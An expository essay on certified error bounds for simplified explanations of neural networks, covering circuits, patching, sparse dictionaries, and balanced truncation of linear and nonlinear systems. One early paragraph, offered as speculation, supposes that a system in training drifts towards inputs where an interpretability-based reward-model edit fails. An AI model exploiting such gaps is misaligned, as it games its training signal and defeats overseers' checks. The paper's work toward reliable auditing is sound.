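# Certified error bounds for simplified explanations of neural network computation

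## What would count as a certified error bound on an explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. People design the training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that algorithm by studying the network's internal computation. Its explanations are almost always simplifications that keep the parts of the network that seem to matter for some behaviour and discard the others, because an account that kept every part would be as hard to understand as the network. Discarding parts changes the output, and a certified error bound is a proof that the change stays within a stated amount for every input in a stated set.

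The demand for such proofs comes mainly from safety work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will act in untested situations. An auditor with those aims cares about rare failures, because an explanation that is accurate on average can be wrong on exactly the prompts where the dangerous behaviour appears. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that optimisation also tends to find such gaps. If someone relies on an explanation to edit a reward model, which scores another system's outputs during training, the system in training may drift towards the inputs where the edit fails. The paper concedes that this is speculation until somebody builds safety measures this way.

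### Layers, circuits and patching

A network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and a neuron is one position in a list. Activations change with the input, while parameters, such as the matrix entries, stay fixed after training.

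Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly abbreviated, the stream after two layers is

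h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

where h₀ represents the input tokens, a₁ and a₂ are the attention outputs and m₁ and m₂ the MLP outputs. Because everything enters by addition, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution and put something else in its place. The formula is a little too clean. Transformers also rescale the stream at each layer, by a factor that depends on the input. For one fixed input the factor is a constant and does little harm to the additive picture, but a proof about many inputs has to deal with it.

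A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two attention heads. A text mentions Mr Dursley, whose name the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text later reaches "Mr D" again, the first head has already recorded that "urs" came after "D", and the second uses that record to make "urs" the likely next token. The circuit discussed most often in this literature contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It is meant to explain indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

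Researchers test a circuit by running the network on an input x while overwriting the activations of everything outside the circuit. This is called patching, or "ablation" in many papers. The discarded components' outputs must be replaced with some value because later layers take them as input. If the patched network still behaves like the original, the circuit has high faithfulness.

### Dictionaries of features

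Neurons and attention heads are awkward units for an explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that corresponds to a direction in activation space. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others.

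Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small model that approximates an activation vector h with a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The sum never equals h exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. A transcoder has a similar design but imitates a computation. It predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again using a few active features. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder produces a replacement model, which people can study in place of the original.

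*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes replacement models for an 18-layer transformer. The largest had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. The mismatch arises partly because errors compound, as each layer's transcoder receives input that earlier transcoders have already distorted. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing error back in at every layer as a constant and freeze the attention patterns. The corrected model then reproduces the original exactly on that one prompt.

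### The claim in symbols

Write f for the original network and g for the simplified one, whether g is a patched circuit or a replacement model. Let Z be a set of inputs, the domain, and δ a number, the tolerance. The claim is

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in Z.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states its guarantees for circuits in this form. A certificate is a proof of that line, usually found by a computer program. The program is sound if it never reports a δ smaller than the true worst case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program could always report a very large δ, such as a billion. The bound should also be tight, meaning close to the true worst case. A bound too large to be informative is called vacuous.

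The line looks definite, but it hides four choices, and a toy network shows how much each of them matters. Let x be a single number between 0 and 1, every value equally likely, and let the explanation discard one neuron that adds

n(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 0.99)

to the output. The neuron is silent until x reaches 0.99 and then climbs steeply to 1. Its average effect is the area of a thin triangle, ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005. Its worst effect is 1, two hundred times as much.

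The error bound δ depends on the domain Z, even when the explanation stays the same. If Z stops at 0.99, the neuron stays inactive and δ = 0. On the full interval δ = 1, and if x could go up to 2, δ would be 101. For image networks, Hadad and colleagues take Z to be a collection of small balls around sample images. For language models, Z might be every prompt that fits a template, or every sequence up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens alone. If Z is small enough to test every input, doing so proves the bound. The certificate guarantees nothing outside Z, and templates can be narrow. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used IOI prompts with eight possible gifts, and they suspect that the circuit could do very badly on a ninth.

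The error also depends on the value that replaces the discarded part. In the toy example, replacing the neuron with zero gives a worst error of 1. Using its mean, 0.005, lowers that to 0.995 but adds a tiny error on almost every input. The constant 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case error, but its average error is much larger because the output is off by 0.5 for 99% of inputs. For real circuits, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four common options: zero, random noise, the component's mean over some dataset, and its value on a different input (resampling). Means and resampled values keep whatever is constant across the dataset, so the circuit still gets some information from the parts it supposedly does without. The choice of replacement can change the scores a lot. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking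 Circuit Evaluation*, measured the faithfulness of the 26-head IOI circuit as 0.956 with mean patching and 0.644 with resampling, where 1 is a perfect score. A stricter test requires the circuit to keep working when the discarded component is set to any value it took during the model's training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this was much harder to satisfy than mean patching, even for models whose training was meant to make circuits easy to find.

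A certified bound also requires a definition of output difference. A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. One can measure the largest change in any logit, the change in the gap between two chosen logits, whether the top token stays the same, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and has no upper limit. If no logit changes by more than δ, then the top token stays the same wherever it leads by more than 2δ, and the KL divergence is at most 2δ. Bounding the change in the gap between two logits, the popular measure for IOI, does not bound the other measures. Both logits could rise by ten without changing the gap, and the model's probabilities for all other tokens would fall sharply.

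The last choice is between the worst case and the average, and here ordinary practice parts company with the inequality above. The usual faithfulness score, in the version that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, is a ratio of two averages over a dataset:

F = mean of [m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] ÷ mean of [m(M, x) − m(∅, x)].

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the logit gap, for the circuit C, the full model M, or the model with everything patched (∅). Because the score averages m over prompts before comparing, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots equally on the other half gets a perfect 1. The score can also exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues found an automatically discovered IOI circuit that scored 1.486, which means it favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

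### Bounds before and after the fact

Engineers who simplify large simulations classify error bounds by when they can be derived. An a priori bound is derived from the full system and the amount of simplification, before anyone runs the reduced model. An a posteriori bound is derived afterwards, from the specific reduced model and often from a specific run. *A Priori Error Bounds for POD-ROMs for Fluids* (2024), a survey of reduced models of fluid flow, recommends a priori bounds for choosing the reduced model's size and a posteriori bounds for certifying that its error stays within limits.

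A priori bounds tend to be pessimistic because they must hold for every input. *A time domain a posteriori error bound for balancing-related model order reduction* (2023) describes a compromise for one family of reduction methods, which is to filter out part of the actual input signal and apply the pessimistic bound only to the rest. The resulting bound is therefore specific to that input.

For a neural network, an a priori bound would let a researcher rank the components, decide how many to drop, and know in advance how large the resulting error could be. For most existing network certificates, someone first proposes a particular g, and a program then tries to prove a δ for it. Such a bound can still cover all of Z, not just one run, because the inputs a bound covers do not depend on when it becomes known.

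### Why a measured score is not a bound

Suppose a researcher tests the toy explanation on 50 random inputs. Each input misses the active region with probability 0.99, so all 50 miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. When they all miss, the measured average and maximum errors are both zero. With 300 samples, the chance of a complete miss drops to about 5%. But if the neuron instead computes 10,000·ReLU(x − 0.9999), its worst effect is still 1, and 50 samples all miss the active region 99.5% of the time. No fixed number of samples can bound the maximum error unless we also know something about how sharply the function can change. Samples can bound a high percentile of the error with a stated confidence, but that is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the maximum.

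The weights provide the missing information. The neuron's formula shows that its output never decreases, so its largest value on the interval is at x = 1, and one evaluation there gives that value. Certification methods for real networks try to do the same thing, but they have to handle far more neurons and can't rely on the function never decreasing.

Real circuits have the same problem as the toy. For the IOI circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of patched values and computed the KL divergence between model and circuit for all million pairs. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. The worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their test was harsher than the original because they mixed prompts and patches more freely. But 14.64 is only the maximum over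 the pairs they tested, so the maximum over all such prompts could be higher. A circuit for a different task, completing a range of years with a later year, did much better. Its maximum was 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts where GPT-2 small itself picks the wrong name. The IOI circuit with the 0.956 score reproduced 15.2% of those mistakes. Mistakes are rare on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so missing most of them has little effect on an average. A gap between the circuit's agreement on mistakes and on correct answers remained when Zhang and colleagues compared only prompts where the model's choice was equally close. Close choices, which a small disturbance can flip, therefore don't fully explain the gap on IOI, though they explain part of it on some other tasks. Restoring a selection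 of discarded attention heads at particular token positions raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, and lowered agreement on the prompts the model gets right by only 0.41 percentage points.

The most direct comparison of sampling and verification comes from image networks, where a program can check the whole domain. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits by testing candidates on samples, then used a verifier to check whether the tolerance held throughout the surrounding region of inputs. It held for 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset.

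### A small error is not yet a correct explanation

A certificate covers only outputs, so something that explains nothing can easily satisfy it. Using the network as its own explanation (g = f) gives δ = 0. A circuit with ten thousand components could have an excellent bound and still be too complex for anyone to understand. Matching outputs also don't show that two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues built corrected replacement models that agree exactly with the original on the prompt each was built for, but they warn that the two may still compute the answer in different ways. They tested this by perturbing both models internally and comparing the effects, which were mostly but not always consistent.

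Incompatible explanations of the same network can all have a worst-case error of zero. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two input bits is true. The search found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly and, for a given circuit, several incompatible readings of which logical step each neuron performs. Each of these explanations matches the network on all four possible inputs, so each is guaranteed to have no error.

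## How does model reduction bound the error of a simplified linear system?

Engineers have had an a priori error bound for one class of systems since 1984. The class is linear systems with fixed coefficients, which they use to model electrical circuits, vibrating structures and much else that stays close to an operating point. Such a system takes an input signal u(t), produces an output signal y(t), and has a vector x(t) of internal variables, called the state, in between. It follows the equations

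x′ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx,

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. A determines how the state evolves on its own, B how the input enters, and C how the state shows in the output. Models of large chips can have millions of internal variables. Most users care only about the map from u to y, so they look for a system with far fewer variables and nearly the same map. In the notation used for networks above, the full system is f, the reduced one is g, and the domain Z is a set of input signals.

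An example with two variables is small enough to follow by hand:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u,  x₂′ = −2x₂ + 0.2u,  y = x₁ + 0.2x₂.

The input drives each variable, which decays at its own rate. The second variable receives a fifth of the input and contributes a fifth of its value to the output. Other one-variable models approximate the system much more accurately than the obvious one, which just deletes the second variable.

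### Two Gramians

A direction in the system's internal state matters to the map from the input u to the output y only if inputs excite it and it affects the output. A separate matrix, called a Gramian, measures each of these two properties.

For the output side, start the system in some state x₀ and apply no input. The state at time t is then e^{At}x₀ and the output is Ce^{At}x₀. Engineers call the integral of a signal's square its energy, and here the output energy is

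∫₀^∞ |Ce^{At}x₀|² dt = x₀ᵀQx₀, with Q = ∫₀^∞ e^{Aᵀt}CᵀCe^{At} dt.

Q is the observability Gramian. Its input-side counterpart is the controllability Gramian, P = ∫₀^∞ e^{At}BBᵀe^{Aᵀt} dt. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) explains that the least input energy needed to bring the system from rest to the state x₀ is x₀ᵀP⁻¹x₀. Directions in which P is large therefore take little energy to reach.

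Nobody has to evaluate these integrals. The integrand of P, call it M(t), has the derivative AM + MAᵀ. Integrate both sides from zero to infinity. The derivative integrates to −BBᵀ, because M starts at BBᵀ and dies away, and the other side becomes AP + PAᵀ. The same steps work for Q, so

AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0.

These are the Lyapunov equations. They are linear in the entries of P and Q, and a computer can solve them directly.

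In the example A is symmetric and B = Cᵀ, so the two equations are the same. Both Gramians have 0.5 and 0.01 on the diagonal and 0.0667 off it. Starting at (1, 0) produces an output energy of 0.5, while starting at (0, 1) produces only 0.01. Reaching (1, 0) takes 18 units of input energy, even though x₁ receives the full input, because any input that raises x₁ also raises x₂, and bringing x₂ back to zero at the right moment takes a lot of energy. Reaching (0.991, 0.132), a state of the same length less than eight degrees away, takes under 2 units.

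Neither Gramian is enough by itself. Rahn describes a direction that barely affects the output but that inputs excite very easily. A small input can push the state so far in that direction that the output changes noticeably. Both Gramians also depend on the choice of units. Recording a variable in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its diagonal entry in P by a million and divides its diagonal entry in Q by a million, though the system is the same.

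Changing coordinates doesn't affect the eigenvalues of PQ. Their square roots are the Hankel singular values, listed in decreasing order as σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. In the example, σ₁ ≈ 0.5089 and σ₂ ≈ 0.00109.

### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation changes coordinates so that the two Gramians are equal, then drops the variables with the smallest Hankel singular values. A standard procedure has four steps.

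1. Solve the Lyapunov equations for P and Q.
2. Factor them as P = SSᵀ and Q = RRᵀ, and compute the singular value decomposition SᵀR = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal of Σ holds the Hankel singular values.
3. Change coordinates to z = Tx, with T = Σ^(−1/2)VᵀRᵀ. In these coordinates both Gramians equal Σ, and engineers call the system balanced.
4. Pick a number r with σᵣ strictly larger than σᵣ₊₁, keep z₁ to zᵣ, and set the other variables to zero in the equations.

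After step 3, reaching the state with zᵢ = 1 and all other variables zero takes an input energy of 1/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the Hankel singular value for zᵢ. The system then releases an output energy of σᵢ, which is σᵢ² times the input energy. If we measure the size of a signal by the square root of its energy, the output is σᵢ times as large as the input.

The gap between σᵣ and σᵣ₊₁ in step 4 keeps the reduced system stable, meaning that its state decays to zero when the input stops. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove this from the balanced Lyapunov equations. If σᵣ equals σᵣ₊₁, the reduced system can be unstable.

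Step 4 is a form of patching with zeros in balanced coordinates. As with circuits, other replacements are possible. A variant called balanced singular perturbation sets each discarded variable's rate of change to zero and solves for the variable's value. This is the value it would settle at if the kept variables and the input stayed constant. Truncation is accurate for very rapid inputs, while the variant is exact for constant ones. According to Stanford's lecture notes *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001), the error bound below covers both methods.

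Gugercin and Antoulas point out in *A survey of model reduction by balanced truncation and some new results* that the computation needed for exact balancing grows with the cube of the number of variables, and the memory with the square. Exact balancing is therefore easy for a few hundred variables but infeasible for a million.

### The bound and its proof

Write ‖u‖ for the size of a signal in the sense above, the square root of its energy. The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs of finite energy. Dale Enns proved the following bound in a 1984 doctoral thesis at Stanford, and Keith Glover proved it independently at Cambridge in the same year:

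‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)‖u‖,

where yᵣ is the output of the reduced system and a value that occurs several times in the sum counts only once. For inputs of size at most 1, the factor in front of ‖u‖ is the tolerance δ. It depends only on the full system and on r, so an engineer can choose r from the list of Hankel singular values before building anything.

The Stanford notes work through a system with seven variables and Hankel singular values 0.1793, 0.1789, 0.1077, 0.1076, 0.00076, 0.00008 and 0.00003. The values drop sharply after the fourth. Keeping four variables gives an error bound of 0.0017, and the true gain of the error is 0.0014. Keeping only two gives a bound of 0.4322, about twice the true gain of 0.2153.

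A system with a single variable shows where the factor 2 comes from. Let x′ = −ax + bu and y = cx. Then P = b²/2a, Q = c²/2a, and the one Hankel singular value is |bc|/2a. Under a constant input of 1 the output settles at a magnitude of |bc|/a, which is twice that. Discarding the variable loses all of it. (A constant input has infinite energy, but a long pulse of finite energy gets as close to this ratio as one likes.)

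The general proof first handles the case where all the discarded variables share one value σ. It defines a system F whose output is the difference between the outputs of the full and reduced systems on the same input. It then adds extra inputs and outputs to F, with weights chosen so that the enlarged system E multiplies the size of every input by exactly 2σ. Setting the extra inputs to zero and ignoring the extra outputs recovers F from E. Neither step can raise the gain, so the gain of F is at most 2σ. The hard part is finding suitable weights, which relies on the balanced form of the Lyapunov equations.

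The rest of the proof removes the distinct values one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each removal, the system is still stable and balanced, and its Hankel singular values are the remaining ones, so the first argument applies again. Each model therefore differs from the one before it by at most twice the value just removed. By the triangle inequality, the first and last models differ by at most twice the sum of the distinct values removed.

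### How tight the bound is

Every reduced model with r variables has an error gain of at least σᵣ₊₁, however it is constructed. Glover (1989), in *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations*, derives this from the operator that maps past inputs to future outputs. If the input stops at time zero, it can affect later output only through the state at that moment. The r + 1 strongest directions of the full system correspond to r + 1 independent past inputs. A model with r variables has too few to distinguish every combination of these inputs, so some nonzero combination contributes nothing to its later output. The full system still responds to that combination with an output at least σᵣ₊₁ times as large as the input, so the error is at least that large.

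The true error of balanced truncation therefore lies between σᵣ₊₁ and twice the sum of the discarded values. If one value dominates the sum, the error is at most about twice that of the best possible model. If the sum consists of a thousand values of similar size, the upper limit is about two thousand times the lower one.

The error often equals the upper bound. This happens whenever all the discarded variables share a single value, and for every r if the system has one input and one output, A is symmetric and B = Cᵀ. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2022), in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, show that only the discarded part needs this kind of symmetry. A system with one input and one output has balanced coordinates in which each variable's input weight and output weight have the same magnitude. The upper bound is exact if the two weights have the same sign for every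 discarded variable, or opposite signs for every discarded variable.

Reiter and colleagues test this on a system with Hankel singular values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The signs agree for the first two variables and differ for the last two. Dropping one variable gives an error of 0.02 and dropping two gives 0.22, each equal to its bound. Dropping three mixes the signs, so the terms partly cancel and the error is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 1.78, below the bound of 2.22.

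Opmeer and Reis (2014), in *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems*, show that such a signed sum gives a lower bound on the error, and they extend the argument to systems with m inputs and m outputs. When all the signs agree, as they do for networks of resistors and capacitors, the error gain is at least 2/m times the sum of the discarded values, counting repeated values each time they occur. This lower bound equals the upper bound when there is one input, but can be a tenth of it when there are ten.

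For any list of distinct Hankel singular values, there is a symmetric system whose error equals the bound. A tighter guarantee therefore has to use more information about the system than these values alone.

The bound can be tightened when discarded values are equal, because it counts repeated values only once. In the seven-variable system, the third and fourth values are 0.1077 and 0.1076, so the bound counts both. The Stanford notes describe generalised Gramians, which satisfy the Lyapunov equations with "≤ 0" in place of "= 0". The resulting values are at least as large as the true ones, and the same theorem holds for them. If a suitable pair of generalised Gramians raised the fourth value to match the third without changing the others, the bound for keeping two variables would fall from 0.4322 to about 0.217, very close to the true error of 0.2153.

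### What happens to the readable coordinates

In the two-variable example, balanced truncation keeps the mixture z = 0.991x₁ + 0.132x₂. The reduced model is

z′ = −1.0175z + 1.0177u,  y = 1.0177z.

The reduced system's error is bounded by 2σ₂ ≈ 0.00218, and it reaches that bound under a constant input of 1, where the full system's output settles at 1.02 and the reduced system's at about 1.0178. Deleting x₂ instead leaves only x₁, which settles at 1, so the error is 0.02, about nine times larger.

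The comparison slightly favors balanced truncation, because that method also adjusts the coefficients of what it keeps. If we keep x₁ as it is but raise its output weight from 1 to 1.02, constant inputs produce no error, and the largest error then comes from inputs that oscillate at a moderate frequency.

| Model with one variable | Gain of the error |
|---|---|
| Keep x₁ unchanged | 0.0200 |
| Keep x₁, raise its output weight to 1.02 | 0.0067 |
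| Balanced truncation | 0.0022 |
| Lower limit for any such model | 0.0011 |

A reduced model can achieve the error in the last row if it may also pass a fixed share of the input directly to the output. Glover's method of Hankel-norm approximation finds such a model whenever the reduction removes a single variable. For larger reductions, finding the best possible model is much harder. According to the Stanford notes, there is no known algorithm whose running time grows less than exponentially with the number of variables.

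Balanced truncation is clearly the better choice for simulation, but less clearly so for explanation. If x₁ and x₂ were the voltages on two capacitors, an engineer could point to the part that x₁ describes. No part of the circuit corresponds to z, and its decay rate of 1.0175 is not that of either capacitor. In a system with a thousand variables, each balanced direction may mix all of them.

The theorem of Enns and Glover bounds the error from dropping balanced directions, which are computed from the system and may or may not be interpretable. It gives no bound for dropping units chosen in advance, such as attention heads, as one does when simplifying a network to a circuit. In this small example, keeping the readable coordinate instead of the balanced one makes the error three times as large if one retunes the output weight, and nine times as large if one doesn't.

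### The assumptions

The theorem depends on linearity from the start, because the Gramians describe every state by rescaling and adding up a few basic responses. The earlier toy neuron, 100·ReLU(x − 0.99), outputs zero until its input passes 0.99. A linear model fitted to small signals would therefore give it no response and a Hankel singular value of zero, yet removing the neuron causes an error of 1 at x = 1. Nonlinear versions of the theorem replace the Hankel singular values with other quantities and require stronger conditions, which the next section describes.

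Without stability, the integrals that define the Gramians may not converge. The system x′ = u, y = x adds up its input without any decay. After one short pulse, its output stays constant forever and has infinite energy, so any model that discards this variable has an infinite error. Variables that decay slowly satisfy the stability assumption but can be important even when their weights are small. A single variable with input and output weights of only 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.001 has a Hankel singular value of 0.01/0.002 = 5, about ten times the larger value in the example above, because small inputs accumulate over a long time.

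The coefficients A, B and C also have to stay fixed, because P and Q summarise all future behaviour under one choice of them. If C changes partway through a run, a direction that barely affected the output may come to dominate it. If A changes, the system may become unstable, since switching repeatedly between two stable matrices can make the state grow without limit. Some sequence models let their coefficients depend on the current input, and a later section discusses how much of this analysis still holds for them.

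The bound assumes that the system's initial state is zero. Suppose we add a third variable x₃ to any system, with x₃′ = −x₃, and include x₃ in full in the output. No input reaches x₃, so its Hankel singular value is zero, and the bound gives zero error for removing it. This is correct if x₃ starts at zero. If it starts at 1, the reduced model misses an output of e⁻ᵗ, so with zero input the bound is zero but the error is not. *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction with A Priori Error Bounds for LTI Systems* (Schröder and Voigt, 2020) handles nonzero initial states by subtracting from the state a copy of its starting value that decays at a chosen rate. The remainder starts at zero, and the decaying copy acts as an additional input with finite energy, so the ordinary theorem applies again.

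In one version of their method, Schröder and Voigt reduce the response to the input and the response to the initial state separately. They keep k variables for the first and ℓ for the second, and obtain

‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σₖ₊₁ + … + σₙ)‖u‖ + 2(θ_{ℓ+1} + … + θₙ)‖z₀‖,

where z₀ describes the initial state and the θ's are the Hankel singular values of a second system that the initial state drives. Earlier repairs were weaker. One had no computable bound, because it turned the initial state into a constant input with infinite energy. Another had an a posteriori bound in which the sum of the discarded values appears to the power 2/3, so that a sum of 10⁻⁶ counts as 10⁻⁴.

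Requiring the input to have finite energy is less restrictive than it looks. A steady sine wave has infinite energy, but Rahn notes that for a system with one input and one output, the same bound limits the amplitude of the error once the system has settled. The bound also covers a run that stops after a finite time, since one can set the input to zero from then on. The Gramians are still computed over an infinite time horizon. Gugercin and Antoulas describe variants that use a limited time interval or frequency band. These work well in practice, but they have no guarantee of stability and no error bound.

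An energy bound is less useful for limiting the error at a particular moment, because all the energy can fall within a short spike. In discrete time, where signals advance step by step as text does, the bound still limits the error at each step. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), an interpretability paper, uses a discrete-time form of the theorem that also weights the inputs by their strength in each direction.

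*Intrinsic Structure* shows that the weighted bound never exceeds the classical one multiplied by the largest input strength. If each of N tokens contributes an input of size at most 1, the total input has size at most √N. The classical bound then guarantees that the output error at any single step is at most 2√N times the sum of the discarded values, a guarantee that weakens as the text gets longer.

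The last assumption is that P and Q are exact. With millions of variables, they are too large to compute or store, so engineers use low-rank approximations. Zhang and Li (2024) point out in *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* that, strictly speaking, the classical bound doesn't apply to the resulting models. The approximations generally approach the true Gramians from below, so the computed Hankel singular values are too small or at best correct. Doubling their sum may therefore give a bound below the true worst-case error, which makes the procedure unsound in the sense defined earlier.

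Zhang and Li prove replacement bounds for two measures of error other than the worst-case gain. If the Gramians are wrong by ε, these bounds include an extra term of order ε^(1/4), which they call "pretty disappointing". A Gramian error of 10⁻⁸, for example, contributes 10⁻² times some constants. For systems small enough to handle in full, the generalised Gramians are a sound alternative because they overestimate the true Gramians. A solver can return a slightly inflated pair of matrices, and a separate program can check the two inequalities without relying on the solver.

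## Which nonlinear systems have comparable reduction bounds?

Jacquelien Scherpen's *Balancing for nonlinear systems* (1993) extended balancing to nonlinear systems, but the error bound that Enns and Glover proved for linear systems in 1984 did not carry over. The paper replaces the two Gramians with two energy functions. The controllability function gives the least input energy that brings the system from rest to a state x₀. The observability function gives the output energy the system releases when it starts at x₀ with no input. For a linear system these are, up to a constant factor, the quadratic forms x₀ᵀP⁻¹x₀ and x₀ᵀQx₀.

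For a nonlinear system, the functions can have almost any shape, and finding them means solving partial differential equations with one dimension per state variable. For a system with 20 variables, a grid with ten points per dimension needs 10²⁰ values. Researchers have since approximated the functions by Taylor series around a resting state, which takes far less computation. But a truncated series is accurate only near that state and provides no inequality that holds at every state, so it gives no error bound. *Model reduction of nonlinear systems with bounded incremental L2 gain* (Besselink, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer, 2011) likewise states that Scherpen's method guarantees the reduced model is stable near its resting state but provides no error bound.

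### Why the theory compares pairs of trajectories

Scherpen's observability function measures the output energy that an initial state produces when the input is zero. This is enough for a linear system because the output is the sum of the response to the initial state and the response to the input, so removing part of that state changes the output by the same amount whatever the input is.

In a nonlinear system, how much a state variable affects the output can depend on the input. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each decay at rate 1 and each receive their own input, and the output is the product x₁x₂. If the system starts at (0, 1) with no input, x₁ stays at zero and so does the output. The observability function is therefore zero at (0, 1), which suggests that x₂ is unimportant there. But if an input holds x₁ at 10, the output is 10x₂, and deleting x₂ removes the entire output.

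Redmann (2025), in *Model reduction for fully nonlinear stochastic systems*, distinguishes how much output a direction produces by itself from how much the output changes when that direction is removed from a running system. Linear theory can treat these as the same question. An error bound depends on the second quantity, so it has to compare two trajectories with the same input.

The matching form of stability is incremental stability. Start two copies of a system at different states a(0) and b(0), and give both the same input. The system is incrementally exponentially stable if there are positive constants k and λ such that

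|a(t) − b(t)| ≤ k e^(−λt) |a(0) − b(0)|

for all starting states and inputs. Every stable linear system has this property, because the input cancels from the equation for a − b.

Some nonlinear systems have it too. In x′ = −x − x³ + u, the difference between two trajectories obeys

(a − b)′ = −(a − b)(1 + a² + ab + b²).

The last factor is never below 1, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Changing one sign destroys this. For x′ = x − x³ + u,

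(a − b)′ = (a − b)(1 − a² − ab − b²),

and the gap grows while both trajectories are near zero. With u = 0 this system has two stable resting states, −1 and 1, and an unstable one at 0. Trajectories that start at −0.001 and 0.001 end up 2 apart.

No reduction method can avoid this with a better proof. Suppose the output is x and the system starts at 0. Any brief positive input, however weak, sends the state to 1, where it stays, so the output has infinite energy. Therefore no fixed multiple of ‖u‖ can bound the error of a model that drops this variable.

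### The bound and where its two conditions come from

Besselink, van de Wouw, Scherpen and Nijmeijer (2014), in *Model reduction for nonlinear systems by incremental balanced truncation*, define both energy functions for pairs of states. The incremental observability function is the largest possible energy of the difference between the outputs of two copies of the system that start at a and b and receive the same input. The incremental controllability function is the least possible energy of the sum u_a + u_b, where the inputs u_a and u_b bring two copies from rest to a and b. Kawano (2021), in *Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing*, finds the difference u_a − u_b more natural, but the proof below uses the sum.

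These functions are no easier to compute than Scherpen's, so the 2014 paper also has a generalised version that bounds them with quadratic functions. This makes the computation feasible, but the error bound may be larger. *Generalized incremental balanced truncation for nonlinear systems* (2013), a conference paper, applied the generalised method to a nonlinear electronic circuit.

For a system x′ = f(x) + Bu, y = Cx, the generalised method needs two positive definite matrices P and Q such that, for every pair of states a and b,

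2(a − b)ᵀQ(f(a) − f(b)) ≤ −|C(a − b)|²,

2(a − b)ᵀP⁻¹(f(a) − f(b)) ≤ −|BᵀP⁻¹(a − b)|².

If f(x) = Ax, these are the Lyapunov inequalities for generalised Gramians. From here the procedure is the linear one. Change coordinates so that P and Q both equal a diagonal matrix Σ with entries σᵢ, and set the variables with the smallest σᵢ to zero. If f is also odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x), and both models start at rest, then

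‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ)‖u‖.

This bound has the same form as the linear one and holds for every input of finite energy. The σᵢ are no longer unique, because many pairs P and Q can satisfy the inequalities. A better search over these pairs can therefore give a smaller bound.

The proof is short enough to follow in full, and it shows why f has to be odd. Suppose first that all the discarded variables share one value σ. Write x̂ for the reduced model's state, padded with zeros. It satisfies the full system's equations except in the discarded rows, where the right-hand side has some value v although the variables stay at zero. Consider two quantities that start at zero and never become negative:

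V₋ = (x − x̂)ᵀΣ(x − x̂) and V₊ = (x + x̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + x̂).

With x₂ for the discarded part of x, the first inequality gives

V₋′ ≤ −|y − yᵣ|² + 2σx₂ᵀv.

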